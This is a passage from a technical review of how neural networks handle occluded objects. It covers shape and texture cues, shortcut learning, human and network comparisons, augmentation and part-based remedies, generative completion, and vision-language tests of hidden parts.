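| Range of coarse and fine detail that the network needs | 0.83 | 0.55 |

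These correlations come from models that differ in size, training data and architecture, so they don't show that using the arrangement of parts causes the other improvements. SigLIP and DINOv2, for example, learned from far more pictures than the older classifiers, which could have improved their results on every test. Whether shape bias itself makes networks more robust is a separate question.

### How far attention has to reach

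A vision transformer can use the arrangement of distant parts only if information passes between their patches. Doshi and colleagues tested this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into 256 patches. They restricted one layer at a time, so that each patch could draw information only from patches within one or two steps, or only from patches farther away. The class token, an extra representation that collects information about the whole picture, could still draw on every patch.

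Blocking the distant patches lowered the Configural Shape Score sharply in the middle layers, while blocking the nearby ones made almost no difference. Blocking distant patches had less effect in ViT-B/16, which had a much lower score to begin with.

The two conditions remove very different numbers of connections. If steps are counted horizontally and vertically, only 13 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself. Keeping only connections to these patches therefore removes about 95% of the possible connections, while blocking them removes about 5%. A fairer comparison would keep 13 distant patches, chosen at random, and test whether they worked better than 13 nearby ones. The result is still useful for the cross, because a model that cannot pass information across the rectangle in its middle layers probably cannot use the left arm to infer the right one.

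The way a transformer represents position also seems to matter. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each position in the picture, and it scored 23.6%. Five variants that encode the distance and direction between patches scored between 38.9% and 52.8%. A network needs this relative information to detect that one arm lies opposite another.

### What classification training rewards

Texture and small pieces of outline can both be shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on the training distribution but fail when conditions change. In Funke's experiment with open and closed outlines, for example, a BagNet learned to classify an outline as open if it contained a short line with a loose end.

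In classification training, working out what is hidden seldom lowers a network's error by much. If a cat sits behind a fence, the correct label is "cat" whether or not the network represents the parts of the cat behind the boards. The usual training error for one picture is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 from the fur and one ear, and completing the outline raises it to 0.99, the error falls by only 0.04. Completion helps much more when the visible parts fit several categories. For example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the error by 0.59.

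ImageNet probably contains few pictures in which a network must complete an occluded object to recognise it. Baker and colleagues note that its photographs tend to show a single object in the foreground, and the BagNet results show that a few small patches are often enough to identify it. Completion would therefore help little on most pictures, whereas a network that already recognises fur can use it without learning anything new.

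With the circles and squares, both the elements and the overall shape predicted the label perfectly in training, and AlexNet relied on the elements. When the elements no longer predicted the label, it learned the new task just as quickly, and did almost as well when only its final connections were adjusted. The coarser features were apparently already available in the network, but the original task didn't require them.

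A stronger claim is that networks use an easy cue even when a harder one is more reliable. Doshi and colleagues attribute brittle classification to models relying on "spurious yet linearly separable features" when several cues predict the label. Such features are easy to use because the network's last layer can read them with a simple weighted sum. Baker's experiment cannot test the stronger claim, because both cues always matched the label in training. Researchers could test it by making the overall shape match the label in every training picture and the elements match it in only 90% of them. If the network still classified conflict figures by their elements, ease of extraction would have outweighed reliability.

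It is also risky to assume which cue is easier for a network to learn. Baker and colleagues (2020) cite evidence that networks start to classify by shape sooner than by texture during training, and that randomly cropping the training pictures pushes them towards texture. When a cropped picture shows only part of an animal, its fur may be more useful for classifying it than its outline.

The useful cues also differ between kinds of pictures. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on satellite and medical images, it relied more on texture for satellite images and more on colour for most of the medical sets. This supports the idea that networks learn whichever cues work in their training data, but not every such cue is a shortcut, since texture may be the right way to recognise a field from above.

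Other kinds of training reward a network more for relating parts to wholes. DINOv2 is trained to match its response to a small crop of a picture with another network's response to a larger crop. Doshi and colleagues suggest that this explains its high score, since the small crop leaves out much of the object. But their comparison does not isolate the training method, because the models differ in other ways.

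They also argue that predicting missing pixels, as an MAE does, is not enough to produce this use of arrangement. That is surprising because Li's MAE restored the arm of the cross and Wen's MAE did very well with scrambled photographs. The difference may come from the anagram test's readout, which required MAEs to name animals through added classification layers. Li and Wen found that classification training lowered models' scores on scrambled pictures. A model could also use arrangement to fill a gap without using it to name an animal.

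### What the explanations predict for the cross

A classifier that relied only on texture should have trouble with the cross even when nothing covers it, because a full cross, a T on its side and a notched fragment all have the same flat black surface. Texture gives no reason to prefer local or global completion. It also can't explain the MAE's fourth arm, since a flat black surface doesn't indicate where an arm should end.

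A network that relies on local shape could distinguish the figures by counting their corners, which could easily be mistaken for completion. A full cross has eight corners that point outwards and four that point inwards, while the T has six and two. With the right arm hidden, the visible part of the cross also has six and two, not counting the corners where it meets the rectangle. A network that counted corners would therefore treat the occluded cross like a T, as if it had continued the edge.

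The same network could also seem to complete the cross globally. If it treats the rectangle's border as part of the cross, the notch adds two outward corners and two inward ones, bringing the totals to eight and four, the same as for a full cross. To rule this out, researchers could move the visible arms apart while keeping every corner. A network that only counts corners should respond much the same way, whereas one that completes the figure should no longer treat it as a cross or a T.

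The shortcut explanation predicts that changing the training pictures can change the completion, because the easiest rule to learn depends on those pictures. The completion did change when Li's team trained an MAE on texforms. For the same reason, the explanation does not predict one particular answer. It also overlaps with the texture and local-shape explanations, since they describe which cues a network uses and it concerns why the network learned them. For example, a network that counts corners because corners were enough in training fits both the local-shape and shortcut explanations.

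That flexibility is also a weakness, because researchers can call almost any error a shortcut after seeing it. For a useful test, they have to specify the suspected rule first. If the rule is that three arms and a grey rectangle mean "cross", they could slide the rectangle to one side and reveal that there is no fourth arm. A network that had been completing the cross should then change its answer, but one that had learned the rule would still answer "cross".

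## What completion has to do with robustness

Most pictures in a training set such as ImageNet show one object in clear view. When an object is half hidden, part of it is missing and something else, with its own edges and texture, appears in its place. Either change can mislead a network that learned from clear views, so occlusion is one kind of out-of-distribution test, like noise, blur or an unfamiliar drawing style.

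A system can work out the hidden part of an object only from the rest of the picture and from what it learned in training, so the completed outline adds no new information about that particular object. An ideal classifier could do without it. Completion might still help real classifiers, because it turns an unfamiliar fragment into something closer to the whole objects they trained on. They might also benefit from the earlier step of telling the object apart from whatever covers it.

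### People and networks on occluded photographs

People clearly outperformed vision models in early comparisons. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion* (2019) found that people recognised heavily occluded objects very well, and better than networks of the AlexNet and VGG generation did.

*Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 people with 24 networks and got a different result. Randomly placed circles covered parts of ImageNet photographs, leaving between 7% and 100% of the picture visible. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a masking pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. Networks trained on fewer pictures did much worse as the circles covered more. But several networks beat people on the occluded pictures, mainly ones that were trained on pictures paired with text before their final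 training on ImageNet.

The networks resembled people less in their errors than in their accuracy. More accurate networks generally had difficulty with the same categories as people, but none agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. Tousi's team also compared which categories each observer mistook for which. On this measure, the best two networks, both trained with text, agreed with people about half as much as people agreed with each other. Networks trained with text tended to confuse dogs with bears and trucks with cars, as people do. Those trained on pictures alone often answered "clock" or "bottle" whatever the picture showed, probably because they were classifying the occluding circles, which look like parts of those objects.

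Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps networks infer the hidden parts of objects. Their comparison can't establish this, because the networks trained with text were also trained on far more pictures than most of the others, and one network trained on over 100 million pictures without text also beat people. Larger scale was also associated with better recognition of fragmented objects in Lonnqvist's experiments. The time limit may have lowered people's scores, and the task didn't require people or networks to represent hidden contours.

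Random circles are also an odd sort of occluder. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* used objects cut from videos, hidden by whatever happened to be in front of them. Twenty people sorted them into 23 categories, and the researchers excluded two who did unusually badly. The networks had their final training on fully visible objects only. Swin-B and DeiT-B are vision transformers, and the Swin-B in this table also trained on blends of two pictures:

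| Observer | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT-B | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |

The researchers conclude that all the networks lose accuracy at about the same rate, so none has an advantage specific to occlusion. On their larger test set, accuracy fell by 29.7 percentage points for Swin-B and 32.5 for VGG-16 between fully visible objects and mostly hidden ones. But Swin-B kept 67% of its original accuracy and VGG-16 only 57%, so the conclusion depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of original accuracy. The researchers also suggest that improving a network on clear pictures would improve it on occluded ones. That may be true, but their evidence comes from comparing networks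 that differ in many other ways.

The kind of occluder mattered more. When solid grey boxes hid most of the object, Swin-B did almost as well as people. When grids of thin lines hid the same amount, it fell further behind, with a gap of about nine percentage points at the highest level of occlusion. The researchers' preferred explanation is that a fine grid puts some occluder into nearly every patch that a transformer processes, whereas a box leaves many patches clear. This is simpler than crediting people's advantage to completion, although the grids resemble the picket fence in Nanay's example, behind which people see a single cat. The human figures are rough, because only five people took part in each test and each saw 50 pictures.

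### Whether a preference for shape brings robustness

Geirhos and colleagues give a broader argument for making networks more human-like. Their ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs relied more on shape and also recognized distorted pictures better, and they linked the two improvements. Repainting makes texture useless as a clue, but it also shows the network each object in a much wider range of appearances.

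In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects. They trained copies of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet categories, adding different kinds of altered pictures to the ordinary photographs. One kind was edge maps, which keep an object's outlines and remove its texture. They tested each copy on 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and on photographs with 15 kinds of distortion, including noise, blur and frost.

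| Added training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on distorted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the network's shape answers but made it slightly worse at recognizing distorted photographs. The most robust copy of the network gave fairly few shape answers. Because the researchers changed the training themselves, these results are much better evidence about causes than a correlation between finished networks. They show that a stronger preference for shape is not enough to make a network robust, and that varied appearance probably explains most of the benefit of repainting.

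They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the settings that rescale and shift its internal signals, leaving its filters unchanged. Adjusting these settings on blurred pictures raised the network's accuracy on such pictures from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network must already have had features that survive blurring but given them too little weight. AlexNet's results with Baker's circles and squares suggested the same thing.

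Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a general pattern across 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. Models with more shape bias did worse on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Among models not trained on pictures altered to fool them, shape bias correlated only moderately with better recognition of sketches, cartoons and similar images. Part of that correlation comes from the choice of tests, which included repainted photographs, where texture doesn't help.

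Copies that could recognise some objects from very fine detail alone, in pictures that look like noise to people, tended to do better on every test except those using deliberate attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias they measured can explain how well a network generalises.

Neither study included a test designed around occlusion, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. The Configural Shape Score tracked accuracy on noisy pictures more closely than shape bias did, but that evidence is also only correlational.

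### Practice with occluders

Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects*, cite a case where black patches over half of each picture cut a convolutional network's accuracy from about 75% to less than 1%. The most direct remedy is to hide parts of the training pictures.

The researchers trained four copies of CORnet-S, a convolutional network with recurrent connections. They trained one on ordinary ImageNet pictures and the others on pictures partly covered by computer-generated shapes, plain silhouettes of real objects, or real objects with their texture. For comparison, 30 people had classified objects behind nine types of black or white occluder, such as bars and polka dots, after seeing each picture for 100 milliseconds.

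All three kinds of practice improved accuracy. Coggan and Tong then checked whether each copy made more errors with the same occluders as people did. Practice with computer-generated shapes did not reliably change this match. Silhouettes of real objects improved it, and real textures improved it further. Even the best copy, though, accounted for only half of the explainable variation in people's results.

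The researchers warn that their accuracy figures partly reflect how closely the training images resembled the test images, and this resemblance may also affect how well the networks' results match people's. Eight of the nine test occluders were computer-generated. A network trained on similar shapes will do unusually well on some of them, which could make its pattern of results less human for reasons unrelated to how it processes objects.

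*Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition* (2024) found that the answer also depends on how resemblance to people is measured. Training with artificial shapes made the network's errors on individual pictures more like people's, but its pattern of results across types of occluder less so. Replacing category labels with a self-supervised task gave results that were at least as human-like for every kind of training, though this finding does not concern accuracy.

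*Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks* reports that both convolutional networks and transformers trained on images occluded by geometric shapes remained vulnerable to natural occluders. It proposes that people become robust by learning to separate natural objects from each other, rather than by learning to recognise partial views. The training experiments support this explanation for the networks, but applying it to people is an analogy, because nobody controlled what the participants had seen while growing up.

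It is less clear how much of a network has to change. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* compared networks trained with and without occlusion and found that they differed most in their higher layers, which suggests that retraining the top of an existing network could be enough. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) suggests that retraining only a final linear readout may not be enough, because the layers below may already have discarded the spatial detail it needs. These results could be consistent if the useful changes are spread over several upper layers.

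### Leaving the occluder out

Part-based models are designed to keep an occluder from counting as evidence about the object behind it. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a standard convolutional network did not reliably recognise partly hidden objects in real images, even after training on severe occlusion. Its alternative, CompositionalNet, replaces the network's final layers with a model of each object's parts and their arrangement. If foliage hides a car's door but the wheels and windscreen are visible, the model can assign the foliage to an occluder instead of counting the missing door as evidence against "car". CompositionalNet learned to locate occluders accurately from category labels alone, and it recognised partly hidden objects better than the standard network did.

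A second paper from the same year, also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), describes a tension in the design. Recognising the object benefits from features that stay the same when something covers part of the object, but finding the occluder requires features that change.

CompositionalNet lost its advantage on a harder test, which used the objects cut from videos. It recognised 44.0% of those more than half hidden, compared with 55.4% for VGG-16. It was also worse when nothing was hidden (67.9% compared with 75.5%), so its poor performance was not specific to occlusion. The researchers who ran the test suspect that it could not handle the larger variety of scenes and categories.

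*OASIC* (2026) uses ordinary classifiers but alters the picture first. It estimates which pixels belong to an occluder, paints them a uniform grey, and then chooses from a set of classifiers according to how much of the object is hidden. On a summary measure of accuracy under occlusion, this method scored 23.7 points higher than a classifier trained on clear pictures and 18.5 points higher than one trained on occluded pictures. Training on occluded pictures alone therefore raised the score by only about 5 points. These results do not separate the effect of the grey paint from that of choosing the classifier.

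Painting an occluder grey doesn't restore the hidden parts of the object, so if it improves accuracy, part of the damage must come from what the occluder adds to the image. *OASIC* also found that textured occluders hurt accuracy far more than grey ones. The effect of texture varies widely across other networks. When boxes covered more than half of the object, DeiT-B was right 73% of the time with white boxes and 36% with zebra-striped ones, while a plain Swin-B did slightly better with the stripes.

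### Drawing the hidden part first

Generative systems provide the closest test of whether completion itself helps, because they draw the missing part and pass the finished picture to a separate classifier. Yun and Yang (2026) built one such system, AmodalCG, in *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*. It finds the objects in front of the target, and a small vision-language model names the target and detects whether much of it is missing. If so, GPT-4o estimates the full object's size and describes the hidden part. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then fills in the region. If the drawn object touches the edge of the estimated area, the system treats it as cut off and tries again with a larger area.

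The researchers placed each object on a white background and asked CLIP to name it from 80 categories. They tested AmodalCG against three earlier completion systems:

| Picture given to CLIP | Visible part in one piece | Visible part in several pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part only | 34.0% | 21.1% |
| Completed by OWAAC | 40.5% | 27.8% |
| Completed by pix2gestalt | 43.4% | 31.2% |
| Completed by MC Diffusion | 44.7% | 34.5% |
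| Completed by AmodalCG | 45.1% | 40.0% |

The classifier and the objects are the same in every row, so the drawings caused the improvement. With AmodalCG, the gain was larger for objects in several pieces (19 points compared with 11), as expected if completion helps by joining fragments.

It is less clear how much the drawings themselves contributed. CLIP received only a fragment cut out of the photograph, while the systems that drew the rest could use the whole photograph. A drawing of a surfboard may look more like a surfboard because the photograph showed sea around it. AmodalCG also names the object before drawing it, so CLIP's answer partly reflects a name another model has already supplied. Naming can't explain all of the improvement, because pix2gestalt receives no category name and still gained about 9 points, though it does receive the whole photograph. A fairer baseline would give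 CLIP the original photograph with the object marked. For AmodalCG, the researchers could also check how often the small model named the object correctly before anything was drawn.

The drawings are hard to grade. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion* that a cat partly hidden by a sofa could be sleeping, sitting or stretching, so no single answer is correct. Many automatic scores check mainly whether the visible part is unchanged, so they can reward a system that leaves the object unfinished. Fan's group instead use a vision-language model to judge whether the object is complete and consistent. *REVEAL* (2026) extends completion to video, where movement gives more clues about what is hidden.

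These remedies can't be ranked by their measured gains, because each gain was measured on different pictures and against a different baseline. A remedy that gains 11 points over a fragment on a white background might gain nothing over the original photograph.

### Describing what is hidden

Vision-language models can answer questions about a hidden part directly. Watahiki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Perception and Language*, tested this with VACT, a set of 122 questions that each pair a picture with two descriptions. For a photograph of a drinking glass, for example, the right description is that the glass seems to have a back shaped like its front. Wrong descriptions either complete the object incorrectly or deny that anything continues out of sight. The researchers also replaced every picture with a blank image, to find out how far a model could get from the wording alone.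 This table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Observer | Japanese, with picture | Japanese, blank | English, with picture | English, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93 | 91 | 90 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 77 | 88 | 80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-110B | 60 | 56 | 90 | 78 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 67 | 54 | 79 | 62 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 56 | 50 | 70 | 52 |

Claude almost matched people on VACT, but it did nearly as well without a picture. Sensible statements about glasses and horses are easy to tell from odd ones, so a high score is weak evidence that a model completes what it sees. On Japanese questions about colour, Claude did better with blank images (89% compared with 83%). Watahiki and colleagues suspect a language problem, since the Japanese verb in the correct descriptions can mean "can be seen" or "appears to be", and a model that reads it as "can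 be seen" will reject a true statement about something hidden.

The tests took place in December 2024 and January 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Higher scores from these models would be weak evidence that they use the images, given how well the older models did on blank ones. A better test would use each pair of descriptions twice, with two pictures that make opposite answers correct, so that a model could not get both right from the wording alone.

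### When completion hides a defect

Completing objects can make visible details harder for people to find. In Rensink and Enns's search experiment, a disc touching the notched square made the notch hard to find, although it was still in plain view. A network that copied human vision faithfully would have the same weakness, which would be a problem when looking for chipped tiles or broken gears.

Completion can also hide a defect that really is behind something. Suppose a bracket covers one tooth on each of 1,000 gears, and the tooth is broken on 10 of them. A system that always completes the regular shape is right 990 times and misses every broken tooth. Its 99% accuracy would look excellent in a benchmark that scores the overlap between drawn and true shapes, but an inspector would find it more useful if the system reported that the tooth is out of sight.

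Systems that leave out the occluder carry a related risk. *OASIC* finds occluders by looking for anomalies, and it names medical imaging as a possible use. A tumour or a crack is also an anomaly, so the same step could paint over what a doctor or engineer is looking for. This risk follows from the method, but no one has measured such a failure.

Generative systems can also add things. Yun and Yang found that the language model in AmodalCG sometimes described objects that were absent from the picture but common in similar scenes, such as a microphone in a woman's hand. Fan's system makes uncertainty more explicit by listing several possibilities for the hidden part, with a confidence for each. When it runs automatically, however, it draws only the most likely one, which for the gear would nearly always be a whole tooth.
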